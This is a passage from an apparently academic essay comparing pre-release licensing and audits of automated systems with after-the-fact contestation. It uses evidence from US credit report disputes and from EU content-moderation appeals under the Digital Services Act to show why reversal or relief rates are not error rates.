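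Malgieri and Pasquale (2023), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, propose making high-risk AI unlawful until its provider has a licence. To get one, the provider would have to show that the system is secure, accurate, non-discriminatory, appropriate for its purpose and open to correction. The burden of proof would fall on the provider, who knows the system, instead of on the person it harmed.

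Part of the argument for testing first is that people can't protect themselves. Someone with a job and a family has no time to find out which of thousands of companies hold data about them and whether each one uses it properly. An explanation of an automated decision may not help either, since it can be nearly impossible to say why a complex model reached a particular result. And a company may treat a small fine as a cost of doing business.

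Acting late can also force regulators to choose between two harms. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked Replika, an app that offers AI companions, and later ChatGPT. Malgieri and Pasquale think the authority was right to act, but they cite press reports of distress among users who had come to depend on the apps. By that stage, both keeping the systems and banning them would hurt people. A licence would avoid this choice only if the audit found the problem before release.

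Malgieri and Pasquale suggest that licensing could begin with the most troubling practices of the largest companies, perhaps with systems that affect more than a million people. This is their reply to the practical objection that no agency could license the huge number of AI systems already in use. They complain that regulators lack the money and staff to pursue harms afterwards. The same shortage would affect licensing, but they say licence fees could pay for the work. In the United States, companies might object that licensing restricts free speech. Malgieri and Pasquale compare licensing to a parade permit, which protects public safety without controlling what the marchers say.

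### The legal case for remedies afterwards

The main argument for relying on later remedies is that nobody can test for a harm they haven't imagined. Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, distinguishes risk, which regulators can manage in advance, from uncertainty about outcomes that nobody can foresee. Because generative AI and the settings where people use it are both complex, Howell expects some harm while society learns. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, also argues that even sophisticated checks before release can't reliably anticipate harms that emerge only in real use, and that scholars have paid too little attention to what should happen afterwards.

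But victims may be unable to prove a harm that nobody foresaw. Tran acknowledges that the opacity of AI puts claimants at a disadvantage, and points to proposals that would make the developer or user of a system disprove fault. Jurisdiction can also be an obstacle. An Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. He knew about the statement and where it came from, but the case would have raised difficult questions about which country's courts could hear it and which country's laws applied, and it did not go ahead.

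The argument from uncertainty is also weaker for disasters. According to Kaminski, complex systems tend to produce many small failures and a few very large ones, and no payment afterwards can undo the worst of them. One response is the precautionary principle, under which regulators try to prevent serious harm without waiting for proof that it will occur. The United States already takes this approach to new medicines and nuclear reactors, which need a regulator's approval before anyone may use them. But the principle can also delay or block systems that would have been safe.

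Other arguments for contestation do not depend on whether it finds more faults. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) note that American proposals focus on governing whole systems in advance, and they call for an individual right to challenge AI decisions as well. They base this right on due process, the legal principle that people should get a fair hearing when a decision affects them. A hearing can correct mistakes, but it also respects the person's dignity and may make the system seem more legitimate.

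An audit can't easily provide this, because it deals with people in the aggregate. Kaminski observes that a risk assessment may dismiss even an immense harm to one person if the benefits to everyone else are large enough. It may also be based on an average person whom many real people don't resemble. A challenge allows an exceptional case to be heard, and might persuade the decision-maker not to use such a system at all. Kaminski thinks that risk regulation, by contrast, usually assumes that developers should fix a technology so that people can use it.

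Hearings cost money and may use up part of the saving that made automation attractive. Reviewers may trust the machine too much to take a challenge seriously. An individual right to contest decisions does little for people who haven't noticed the harm. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes a group right to contest AI systems, which could help people pool their cases, but someone would still have to suspect a problem and organise the group.

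Later claims can also keep safety rules up to date, since each new case may expose a gap in them. Kaminski warns that without this feedback, the rules may stop changing while the technology continues to develop. Regulators can instead revise the rules by consulting developers regularly, but this gives the industry a chance to shape them in its own favour.

Few of these scholars want to rely on one strategy. Malgieri and Pasquale present licensing as a complement to lawsuits and later audits, and Kaminski and Urban want contestation in addition to rules set in advance. It is harder to decide whether passing an audit should protect a developer from claims. Under what Shavell described as a general legal principle, a firm can meet every safety requirement and still be liable. There are exceptions, such as *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), in which the US Supreme Court held that federal regulation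 of medical devices ruled out certain claims under state law.

Such protection could be expensive in the two-firm example. With q = 0.8, a standard of 2.30 works well only because the fear of lawsuits makes the dangerous firm spend 4.38. If meeting the standard protected that firm from lawsuits, it would spend 2.30, and the average cost would rise from 4.47 to 7.80.

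## Credit reports: errors measured against errors disputed

Credit reports are a useful test of contestation because researchers have measured both the errors in them and the disputes about them. Private companies called credit bureaus compile these reports from what lenders and debt collectors tell them about a person's debts and payments. Statistical models turn each report into a credit score, which lenders, landlords, insurers and employers use to screen applicants, so one error can distort many decisions. Americans cannot stop the three largest US bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, from collecting and selling their data.

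### The right to dispute

Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970, and the law now covers almost every step of the contestation chain. Mithal, an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), told a Senate subcommittee that a lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must notify the person that they can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it. Under amendments from 2003, everyone can also get free reports once a year, so people can check their files before anyone turns them down.

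A person who finds an error can dispute it with the credit bureau or with the *furnisher*, the lender or debt collector that supplied the information. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now enforces the act alongside the FTC. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025), a settlement with Equifax, sets out the deadlines for handling a dispute. The credit bureau has five business days to notify the furnisher and pass on all relevant information. It must finish a "reasonable reinvestigation" within 30 days, or 45 if the person sends more evidence during that time, and report the result within another five business days. If the credit bureau deletes an item as wrong or unverifiable, it can't restore the item unless the furnisher certifies that it is complete and accurate.

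Someone who is still dissatisfied can complain to the CFPB, which forwards the complaint to the company and requires a response. They can also sue.

The act's main preventive rule, section 607(b), requires credit bureaus to maintain reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy". The rule applies even if nobody complains, but it covers procedures, so a wrong entry is not automatically a violation. It also doesn't require anyone to check a file before lenders start using it. Since 2012, the CFPB has had the power to examine the larger credit bureaus, which is closer to a police patrol than to an audit before release.

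### An accuracy study with a helper

Counting the errors that people have missed means examining files whether or not anyone has disputed them, and the 2003 amendments required the FTC to do this. In its 2012 study, 1,001 randomly selected people reviewed their credit reports, 2,968 in total, with a trained study associate, looking for errors that could affect their credit standing. The researchers encouraged anyone who found such an error to dispute it in the ordinary way, then obtained the reports again. If something had changed, they treated the error as confirmed and got a new score from Fair Isaac, which develops the FICO credit score.

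| Result | People | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Found a potentially material error and disputed it | 262 | 26% |
| Had at least one report changed as a result | 206 | 21% |
| Had a credit score change | 129 | 13% |
| Moved to a better risk tier, which would probably make credit cheaper | About 50 | 5% |

Most of the confirmed errors were in accounts with businesses, such as a wrong balance or a payment wrongly marked late, or in debts sent to collection agencies. Only one participant in 250 had a credit score change of more than 100 points.

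Lenders were already using the files, so the study was not an ex ante audit, but like auditors, the researchers didn't wait for complaints.

The FTC study's figures are less certain than its sample size suggests. Only 3.9% of the people the FTC's researchers approached took part, according to PERC (2017), a research organisation that ran an industry-funded study of the same question. The FTC matched its participants to the public on demographics and credit scores, but people who already suspected an error may have been more willing to join. The low response rate is a bigger concern than sampling error, which would give the 21% figure a margin of only about 2.5 percentage points if the sample were perfectly random.

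"Confirmed" also means only that a company changed something. Credit bureaus sometimes delete accurate items or keep wrong ones. The CFPB later found that Equifax had sometimes deleted accounts whether or not the furnisher's response showed that the information was correct.

Other studies give lower rates, though none suggests that errors are rare. In the CFPB study *Disputes on Consumer Credit Reports*, Sandler (2021) notes that the industry-funded research found somewhat fewer errors than the FTC did, but that differences in method probably reduced the number of disputes. A 2021 survey by the magazine publisher Consumer Reports found account errors for 11% of participants. Sandler thinks this figure is probably too low because the survey overrepresented groups that tend to have fewer errors.

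In 2015, the FTC surveyed 121 people from the first study who had at least one unresolved dispute. Of these, 37 now accepted that the report had been right, and 84 still thought that some of the disputed information was wrong. Of those 84 people, 42 planned to give up, 38 planned to continue, and four had not decided.

Some of the 84 may have been mistaken. But more than half of the 121 had probably got one disputed item changed and not another, since only 56 people in the original study had failed to get any change. These people knew how to dispute an error, had succeeded at least once, and had begun with a helper's support. If people like this give up, a closed dispute is weak evidence that the report is correct.

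### Who disputes without help

The FTC's participants had someone to open their files and explain them. Most people have to do this alone, and there is less evidence about how often they manage it. Sandler searched about five million anonymous records from one credit bureau for a code that marks an account as disputed. Among accounts opened between 2012 and 2019, the share that had ever carried the code ranged from 0.5% for store cards to 2.1% for general credit cards. For debts in collection, it was almost 5%.

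These figures and the FTC's 26% measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that people miss nearly all errors. The FTC counted people, each with many accounts and three reports, whereas Sandler counted accounts at a single company. Sandler's records were also quarterly snapshots, so they miss any dispute that a company settled between snapshots. And they show only who disputed something, not how many people had looked at their files.

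Delay is easier to measure. Disputed accounts had been on file for an average of more than two years before the code appeared, and disputed student loans for almost three. Some of the errors may have arisen long after the account was first reported, so people may have taken less time to notice them. Still, lenders may have used some of these files for years before anyone objected.

Sandler found that people who disputed were generally younger and had lower credit scores than those who didn't. In neighbourhoods with a Black majority, 2.8% of car loans had a dispute code at some point, compared with 0.8% in neighbourhoods with a white majority. The gap shrank but remained after Sandler accounted for age, credit score and neighbourhood income. Theories of complaining might lead one to expect a different pattern, as Felstiner and colleagues suspected that people with social advantages would be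 better at turning an injury into a claim.

These groups may suffer more errors. Another explanation is the notice that lenders must send after a refusal. People with low scores are refused more often, so they get more notices and have more reasons to check their files. If so, the law's first step works, but mainly for people whom a lender has already turned down. Someone with a good score who pays slightly too much for a mortgage because of an error may get no prompt to check.

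This evidence doesn't settle whether people leave obvious errors undisputed. People can easily recognise an error in their credit file, but only once they open the file. 262 people filed disputes after the FTC's researchers gave them a helper and encouragement, and nobody knows how many would have done so unprompted.

### Errors that nobody disputes

Borrowers have little reason to dispute an error in their favour, such as a missed payment that the lender forgot to report, or to protest a loan granted by mistake. Mithal noted that errors can lead lenders to give credit to people they would otherwise have refused. The FTC's count probably understates errors in borrowers' favour, because it depended on what participants chose to dispute. In Sandler's data, the average credit score rose by 3 to 13 points, depending on the type of loan, after a dispute code first appeared. This fits the idea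 that people mostly challenge information that hurts them.

Finding errors that favour the consumer requires someone with no stake in the file. When the CFPB examined Equifax, it found that the company had wrongly deleted some people's bankruptcies and wrongly kept others. A person whose bankruptcy was wrongly deleted would be unlikely to complain, though a lender might have.

A credit score can also be wrong even when the file has no errors. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) linked TransUnion credit files for 50 million people to property and demographic records, and tested how well a widely used score predicted whether mortgage applicants would later default. They found that the score was 7% to 9% less accurate for minority or low-income applicants, using a standard measure of how well a score separates people who default from people who don't.

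For rejected applicants, Blattner and Nelson used repayment of other debts, such as car loans, as a substitute for mortgage repayment. This was reasonable because default on such loans was closely related to mortgage default among approved applicants.

The researchers then asked whether the fault lay in the model or in the data. If the problem was that a single model reflected the majority, training a separate model for each group should have helped. It made little difference, and giving some groups more weight or using more advanced machine learning didn't help much either. Differences in the credit files explained about half of the gap. Many disadvantaged applicants have *thin files*, with few loans or only a few years of history, which give any model little information to base a prediction on.

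The effect on lending could be large. In Blattner and Nelson's model of the mortgage market, the random error in credit scores varied 2.2 times as much for minority applicants as for others. Making the scores equally precise would shrink the gap in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants would go to people whom lenders had been wrong to refuse.

Someone with a thin file can't fix this through a dispute. The law lets people challenge incomplete information, but if a person has had only one loan, a file that lists it is complete. Comparing scores with later defaults across many borrowers reveals the problem, and a developer can do this with past loans before releasing a new score. However, an audit of the model alone might lead the developer to look for a better model, which Blattner and Nelson found would barely help. Thin files also tend to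 stay thin, since an applicant who is refused credit gets no chance to build a history.

The Equifax case included a third kind of error that consumers could not easily see. A coding error caused the company to send lenders inaccurate credit scores. A person whose credit file was correct could have read every line of it without finding anything to dispute.

### What happened to disputes at Equifax

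The CFPB's January 2025 settlement with Equifax describes in detail what happened to people who noticed an error and disputed it. Equifax paid $15 million without admitting or denying most of the findings. At the time, it was handling about 765,000 disputes a month. At this bureau, at least, the problem was too little real review more than too few complaints.

Someone who disputed an item online had to choose a reason from a short list, which covered less than a quarter of Equifax's internal codes. For most disputes about debts, Equifax then sent the furnisher an electronic form with one or two numeric codes, sometimes a short description, and any documents it had accepted. The furnisher replied with a two-digit code meaning that the item was accurate or that Equifax should change or delete it. In the vast majority of cases, Equifax followed the reply without reviewing it, even when it held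 documents contradicting the furnisher.

Equifax often didn't pass those documents on. The company rejected many because they lacked a feature such as a full account number, and it didn't publish its criteria. Its staff didn't look at most documents people uploaded online, which broke company policy.

If someone disputed the same item more than twice in 90 days, Equifax presumed that the later disputes were frivolous unless they contained new information. It had no effective way to tell whether the person was repeating a bad complaint or a good one that it had mishandled. Equifax could also let a deleted error back onto a file when one debt collector sold the debt to another, because the details in the new owner's record no longer matched exactly. The FTC's 2015 follow-up had found that something like this happened to only two people, about 1% of those whose reports had changed, but even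 a small percentage affects many people at Equifax's scale.

People who won their disputes might not have known it. Some letters stated both that Equifax had verified an item as accurate and that it had deleted the item. Over more than a year, about 250,000 people received letters stating that a finished investigation was still under way.

Equifax also had no process for considering whether a furnisher had a systemic problem. If a lender's software wrongly marked thousands of payments as late, Equifax would send each borrower's dispute back to that lender separately, and the lender could confirm its own mistake each time.

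The CFPB's findings cover only Equifax, but TransUnion appears to have been under similar pressure. According to ProPublica (2026), a nonprofit newsroom, TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes over 38 million items in 2021. That is about 220,000 items per worker, or nearly 900 every working day, so the workers could not have given most items much attention. TransUnion told ProPublica that it has since added staff, but would not say how many.

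One of ProPublica's cases went from dispute to regulatory complaint to lawsuit. Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, lost about 85 points from her credit score because of her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan. She disputed it twice with the three credit bureaus and then complained to the CFPB. All three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt as hers. In December 2025 she sent another dispute by certified mail, with a letter from the loan's account manager stating that she was not responsible. TransUnion answered with a postcard saying it believed the request had not come from her. She sued all three bureaus the next month.

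Sheppard sorts out other people's finances for a living. She noticed the error, knew its source and had written proof, but after almost a year of disputes it was still on her credit report.

### The flood of complaints

In June 2026 the CFPB reported that the complaints it received about credit or consumer reporting rose from more than 150,000 in 2019 to more than five million in 2025. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) puts the 2025 total at about 5.8 million, including 5.1 million about the three big credit bureaus.

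One person can send the same complaint to as many as four companies at once, and the CFPB counts each copy, so these numbers don't show how many people complained. The form has worked this way since 2017, so the counting method alone doesn't explain the growth, although the agency reports that people now send more complaints per session and come back more often.

The causes are in dispute. The CFPB blames several, including credit repair firms, which charge people to challenge negative entries on their reports, and social media personalities who urge their followers to complain. It also mentions AI tools that can act on a person's behalf, but doesn't estimate how many complaints they write.

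Consumer advocates think the agency and the industry exaggerate the abuse. The National Consumer Law Center (2026) attributes the huge number of complaints to endemic faults in credit reporting. It notes that in 2024 the CFPB itself said only about 3% of credit reporting complaints were flagged as possibly involving an unauthorised third party.

The 3% figure doesn't rule out heavy use of ready-made complaints. Someone who copies a letter from a video and sends it in their own name is not a third party, and a credit repair firm that hides its role may not be flagged as one. FrankonFraud's *How the CFPB Complaint Database Was Overrun* (2026), a post on a fraud industry blog, describes a complaint to Experian that ended with the template's instruction to add a name, followed by the name. It also found that companies closed template complaints with a correction more than twice as often as ordinary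 ones. The templates may state the legal problem more clearly, or companies may find it cheaper to delete an accurate entry than to defend it. In the second case, a successful complaint is poor evidence of an error.

The companies' own reports of abuse are just as hard to interpret. In 2025, companies returned about 469,800 complaints of all kinds to the CFPB because they suspected fraud by the consumer. One credit bureau, which the agency doesn't name, made more than 90% of these returns. People often send the same complaint to all three credit bureaus, so this gap probably reflects how that company screens complaints more than who is complaining.

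A tool that writes a complaint in seconds should help people who recognise an error but would never have found the time to object. But if it also multiplies groundless complaints, reviewers will spend less time on each one and may miss the additional errors that people report. Companies also reply in bulk. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) found identical or nearly identical responses that the credit bureaus had each sent more than a thousand times.

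The CFPB has responded by making complaints harder to file. It now requires people with online accounts to verify an email address and a mobile number, and tells them to dispute an error with the credit bureau before they complain. The companies have trouble applying the second rule. About 90% of people who complain about the credit bureaus say they disputed the error first, but from 2024 to mid-2025, Equifax confirmed an earlier dispute in about 37% of complaints and TransUnion in about 30%. Experian usually confirmed one in a larger share of complaints than consumers reported. The companies' record-keeping must differ greatly, so a company may turn away someone who has already disputed the error.

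Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Ends Publication of Consumer Complaint Narratives and Data Visualizations* (2026) reports that on August 14, 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) announced that it would stop publishing people's own descriptions of their problems. The CFPB argued that the descriptions were unverified and gave a "less-than-representative sample of one-sided experiences". Americans for Financial Reform (2026), an advocacy group, had opposed a bill in Congress that would have banned publishing the descriptions.

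The agency is right that complaints are a biased sample, so they can't reliably show how common an error is, but they can show that it exists. Jacobs (2026), in *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers*, describes repeatedly using them as a reporter to find larger trends behind individual grievances. The CFPB will still read the descriptions and share complaint information with other regulators, and the law requires it to keep a public database. But journalists will have a harder time finding out whether a hundred people have described the same fault.

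### Relief rates at three companies

In March 2026 ProPublica used public data on how companies close complaints to compare the credit bureaus' *relief rates*, the share of complaints that each company reported closing with some correction or payment. Experian's rate fell from nearly 20% in 2024 to under 1% in 2025. TransUnion's had been fairly steady for several years, but began to drop in the summer of 2025 and had roughly halved by October. Equifax's rate showed no similar decline.

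ProPublica connected the declines to the Trump administration's cuts at the CFPB. In February 2025 the agency's new acting director ordered it to stop nearly all its work. The agency froze investigations and dropped a lawsuit against TransUnion, and talks with that company over its handling of disputes ended without a settlement. Equifax had signed its own settlement days before the administration took office and remained under a legally binding order. In Shavell's terms, the chance of having to pay for a failure had fallen for TransUnion and Experian.

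A change in the opposite direction supports this explanation. In 2021, all three credit bureaus dealt with most complaints through administrative responses, which return a complaint without addressing its substance. In 2022, the CFPB published a critical report and told the companies how to improve. That year all three began answering most complaints substantively, and relief rates rose over the next few years.

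The number of corrections in the CFPB's figures rose, but that is compatible with a lower rate. The three companies closed more than 1.3 million complaints with non-monetary relief, usually a correction, in 2024, and 2.1 million in 2025. Relief grew by about 60%, while complaints to the CFPB about all financial products roughly doubled, mostly because of credit reporting. The total is also weak evidence about Experian, because nearly all of the 2.1 million must have come from Equifax and TransUnion. Even if Experian had received all 5.1 million complaints about the three companies, a rate below 1% would amount to fewer than 51,000 corrections.

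A more serious problem is that the companies defined relief differently, as the CFPB found when it asked them, so their relief rates can't safely be compared with each other. Comparing a company with its own past is safer, but only if it kept the same definition. The CFPB also found that when companies chose the wrong category, they most often recorded a complaint as "closed with explanation" even though the consumer had received relief. If Experian began labeling its corrections this way, its relief rate could fall sharply even if it treated people the same as before.

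The credit bureaus told ProPublica that many complaints are illegitimate. Experian said it investigates "all legitimate" complaints, but didn't answer specific questions about its decline. TransUnion said it had begun sending to an internal channel any third-party complaints that lack enough documentation.

A rise in groundless complaints can't alone explain why Experian's relief rate fell from 20% in 2024 to below 1% in 2025. If complaints had doubled, every additional one had been groundless, and the company had corrected as many reports as before, the rate would have fallen only to 10%. Complaints would have had to increase more than twentyfold to bring it below 1%. The company must therefore have changed how it decided or recorded cases.

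The argument works better for TransUnion, since a doubling of complaints could halve a relief rate. But complaints to the CFPB had also nearly doubled between 2023 and 2024, when TransUnion's rate held steady, and Equifax had much the same increase in complaints without a similar drop in its rate. TransUnion's new way of handling third-party complaints is a likelier cause. The company may have adopted it to deal with abuse, because it no longer feared the regulator, or for both reasons.

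Three companies are too few to isolate the effect of supervision. They differ in their software, staff and legal strategies, and only Equifax was under an order. The order didn't specifically mention complaints sent through the CFPB, and it gave Equifax about a year to make many of the changes. If the order kept relief from falling in 2025, it probably did so more because Equifax knew the agency was watching than because of the reforms the order required.

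Experian fits the explanation less well. *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026), a review by the law firm Goodwin, notes that the CFPB dropped six other enforcement actions under the credit reporting laws but continued its suit against Experian for failing to investigate disputes properly. A court refused to dismiss the suit in October 2025, according to the CFPB's case summary, *Experian Information Solutions Inc*. The company with the steepest decline was therefore the one the regulator was still suing. Perhaps a lawsuit that may last for years has less effect than regular examinations, or perhaps Experian expected the agency to lose interest. Experian had also argued in a public letter in July 2025 that it should not have to respond to individual CFPB complaints, so its decline may partly reflect a legal position.

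The comparison shows that a relief rate does not measure accuracy. Nothing suggests that Experian's files became twenty times more accurate within a year. Anyone who judged the company only by how many complaints it upheld would have seen a great improvement, even though people with genuine errors may have found it harder to get them corrected.

A better test of supervision would compare complaints that the same person sent to all three companies about the same error. ProPublica describes a Texan who reported a fraudulent account on their credit report to all three. Equifax provided relief, but TransUnion and Experian did not. One case proves little, because the account may have appeared differently in each file. But the CFPB holds millions of complaints, many sent to several companies, and a large set of matched cases would show how differently the companies treat the same evidence. If researchers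 tracked those differences from 2022 onwards, they could also see whether the companies' responses diverged when supervision weakened.

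## Content moderation: what appeals reveal and what they miss

When a platform removes a social media post in the European Union (EU), it must tell the author and give its reasons, whereas Americans have to ask for their credit reports before they can find errors in them. Contestation should therefore work relatively well in content moderation, the enforcement of rules about what people may post. Software also makes most of the decisions. According to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), automated systems carried out 19.3 million of Facebook's 23.8 million removals of posts and other items in the EU in the first half of 2025.

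### The appeal route

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, sets out how people can challenge these decisions. Article 17 requires a platform that restricts a post or an account to send the user a statement of reasons. According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), the statement must describe the restriction, the facts behind it and the law or platform rule at issue. It must also disclose any use of automation and explain how to seek redress. These disclosures cover the first two steps of the contestation chain, noticing the harm and tracing it to the system.

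Article 20 then gives the user six months to complain to the platform itself. Someone who reported a post has the same right if the platform decided to leave it up. Article 21 also lets users take the dispute to an independent body. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, counts nine certified bodies in eight EU countries. Users can generally use them for free because the platforms pay. The platforms must engage with these bodies in good faith but don't have to follow their decisions.

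A right to complain doesn't guarantee a thorough review. Meta took a median of 0.9 hours to decide complaints on Facebook and Instagram, which may mean that most cases were easy or that nobody looked at them for long. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports the European Commission's provisional finding that Meta's appeal process makes it hard for users to explain why they disagree or supply evidence. Meta denies breaking the law. According to the accounting firm KPMG, Article 20, which covers complaint handling, was among the duties that drew the most negative opinions in the yearly audits the DSA requires.

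### How many decisions people appeal

Users appealed 165 million moderation decisions to platforms in the first two years of the Digital Services Act, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The Commission did not compare the appeals with the total number of decisions, but Meta's figures for Facebook and its figures for Instagram (Meta, 2025) allow that comparison for those two platforms in the first half of 2025.

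| Decision | Number | Share appealed | Reversal rate | Share of all decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook removes a post | 23.8 million | 9.5% | 35% | 3.3% |
| Instagram removes a post | 14.3 million | 10.4% | 37% | 3.9% |
| Facebook closes an account | 108.7 million | 3.5% | 23% | 0.8% |
| Instagram closes an account | 43.7 million | 27.2% | 39% | 10.5% |

These percentages are approximate because some appeals and reversals concern decisions from earlier periods. On both platforms, users appealed about one in ten post removals. Instagram users were far more likely than Facebook users to appeal the loss of an account, possibly because more of the removed Facebook accounts were fakes, created in bulk and easy to replace.

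A wider estimate is possible for the second half of 2025, the period covered by the largest platforms' first transparency reports in a common format, which the European Commission announced in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared these reports with a public database where platforms file their statements of reasons. TikTok, Facebook, Instagram and YouTube filed about 458 million statements in that period. They handled about 37.7 million complaints, according to figures from the platforms' reports collected by the analyst Maynard in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*. Complaints therefore equalled about 8% of the number of statements.

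The total number of decisions is uncertain, though. TikTok filed 169 million statements about actions it took on its own initiative under its own rules, but reported 259 million such actions to the Commission. For user posts on YouTube, the figures were 170,000 and 30 million. Trujillo and colleagues could not tell which source was right. If the total comes from the platforms' own reports, the share appealed falls to about 7%. Some complaints may also have come from people who wanted a post removed, so the share of removals that users appealed to restore their own posts could be lower still.

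### Checking the 39% reversal rate

Maynard calculated that the largest platforms fully or partly reversed 39.1% of the complaints they decided in the second half of 2025, or 17.7 million out of 45.3 million. Data from the nine services that disclosed their results support this calculation. They account for 41.2 million of the complaints, and their average reversal rate, weighted by number of complaints, is 39.3%. The rates for the two large Meta platforms, 39.9% and 30.1%, also look plausible, since Meta's reports for the previous half-year give rates of 39% for Instagram and 27% for Facebook when posts and accounts are combined.

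Reversal rates varied widely between platforms, however. TikTok reversed its decision in 46% of complaints, YouTube in less than 10%, and the online shop SHEIN in 94%. Google Search received 17.8 million complaints but didn't disclose how many succeeded, so Maynard left it out of the average. Including those complaints would make the overall rate 28% if Google had rejected them all and 56% if it had granted them all.

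The rise from the Commission's 30% to Maynard's 39% doesn't show that moderation got worse, because the two figures cover different periods and possibly different mixes of services. Platforms also treat complainants differently. YouTube imposed 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints" in the second half of 2025, while all the large platforms together imposed only 438 for unfounded reports of illegal content. The threat of suspension may discourage some bad complaints, but it could also deter valid ones.

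### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Maynard describes the reversal rate as the closest thing the DSA provides to a platform's own error rate, but the two can differ greatly. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, users appeal 1% of the removals, and the platform reverses 30% of those. It has then found 3,000 mistakes, but its appeal records don't show how many of the other removals were wrong. If everyone with a good case appealed, none were, and the error rate is 0.3%. But if the people who appealed had no better cases than the people who didn't, the error rate is 30%, and 300,000 of the removals were mistakes.

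Facebook's figures for different kinds of removal suggest that who appeals matters a great deal.

| Reason for removal, first half of 2025 | Share appealed | Reversal rate | Share of removals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 2.6% | 94% | 2.5% |
| Spam | 3.6% | 27% | 1.0% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 13.7% | 55% | 7.6% |
| Hateful conduct | 21.4% | 12% | 2.5% |
| Bullying and harassment | 23.0% | 17% | 4.0% |

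Facebook restored 2.5% of the items it removed for cybersecurity and the same share of those it removed for hateful conduct, although the reversal rate on appeal was about eight times as high for cybersecurity. Few people appealed cybersecurity removals, but nearly all of them won, while many people appealed hateful conduct removals and lost. Neither the reversal rates nor the 2.5% is an error rate, because nobody reviewed the removals that went unappealed.

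The same problem affects comparisons between languages. Meta also publishes an "automation overturn rate", the share of automatically removed content that it later restored for any reason. On Facebook this was 23.1% for Italian and 5.9% for Slovenian. The Italian filters may be worse, or Italian speakers may appeal more often. Meta calls the measure only roughly indicative, since some restored posts did break the rules and some wrongly removed posts are never restored.

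### What appeals can prove

Reversals still give a minimum for the number of wrongful removals. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper by authors at Meta, points out that each genuine reversal identifies one wrongful removal. If only a few unusual people appeal, this minimum will be far below the true number, but it can't be above it.

In their example, a platform promises that no more than 3% of its removals will be wrong. It removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals, or 4.7%, after appeals. The reversals alone show that the platform missed its target, even without data on the removals nobody appealed. This conclusion would be wrong only if more than 36% of the reversals were made for reasons other than error. For instance, the platform might have restored some posts as a goodwill gesture or because the author supplied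 new evidence.

The method also requires the reversals and removals to come from the same group of decisions. Instagram restored 3.9% of the posts it removed in the first half of 2025. For the second half, it reported a *precision* (the share of removals that are correct) of 97%, which implies that only 3% were wrong. Both figures could be correct, because they cover different half-years and the second includes only automated removals.

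A low number of reversals does not prove that a platform's removals are accurate. If users appeal only 1% of removals, at most 1% can be reversed, so reversals could not reveal a breach of a 3% target even if every removal were wrong. A platform can also lower the number by rejecting more appeals, which would improve the figures without improving the decisions, as with Experian's falling relief rate.

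Article 15 of the DSA requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, but Agarwal and colleagues note that the law doesn't define accuracy or set a target in advance. A platform may therefore define accuracy as the share of decisions that nobody successfully appealed. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), Wei, Zufall and Jia instead proposed using random samples to measure precision and recall, which accounts for missed violations.

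In the example with a million removals, careful reviewers checking a random sample of 1,000 would find about three mistakes if the true error rate is 0.3%, and about 300 if it is 30%. The 95% margin of error is at most about three percentage points, and well under one point when errors are very rare. The sample would require a tenth as many reviews as the 10,000 appeals, and it would include people who never appealed.

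Sampling has its own weaknesses. A sample of 1,000 removals across the EU might include only a handful in Maltese, so each small language would need its own sample. If the reviewers learned the rules from the same manual as the people who trained the filter, they may also repeat the filter's mistakes.

Meta regularly audits random samples of decisions by its algorithms and reviewers, which is a form of monitoring after release. It also audits each new automated tool before release by running it on current posts in a mode that only records what the tool would have done, so that human reviewers can check the results before the tool removes anything.

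### Posts wrongly left up

Appeals should reveal more posts wrongly taken down than posts wrongly left up, since people may never see a post that endangers them. The DSA's notices add to this bias, because a platform that leaves a post up sends no decision to anyone who didn't report it.

Meta's complaint figures for the first half of 2025 fit this prediction. They separate complaints from authors who wanted a post restored from those by users who had reported a post and wanted it taken down.

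| Complaint | Complaints | Successful | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook authors | 2,253,559 | 786,034 | 35% |
| Facebook reporters | 1,942,363 | 190,252 | 10% |
| Instagram authors | 1,494,708 | 559,393 | 37% |
| Instagram reporters | 514,515 | 39,738 | 8% |

On the two platforms together, complaints exposed almost six wrongful removals for every post wrongly left up. Facebook's reporters filed nearly as many complaints as authors did, but won much less often. On Tumblr, a smaller platform, reporters filed 161 appeals in the same half-year. Automattic approved none of them and classed 159 as invalid, according to its *Report Appeals*.

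These numbers alone don't prove that complaints miss a larger share of posts wrongly left up than of posts wrongly taken down. Perhaps reporters often object to posts that they dislike but that break no rule, and platforms mistakenly leave up fewer posts than they mistakenly take down. Testing this requires an estimate of missed violations that doesn't depend on complaints.

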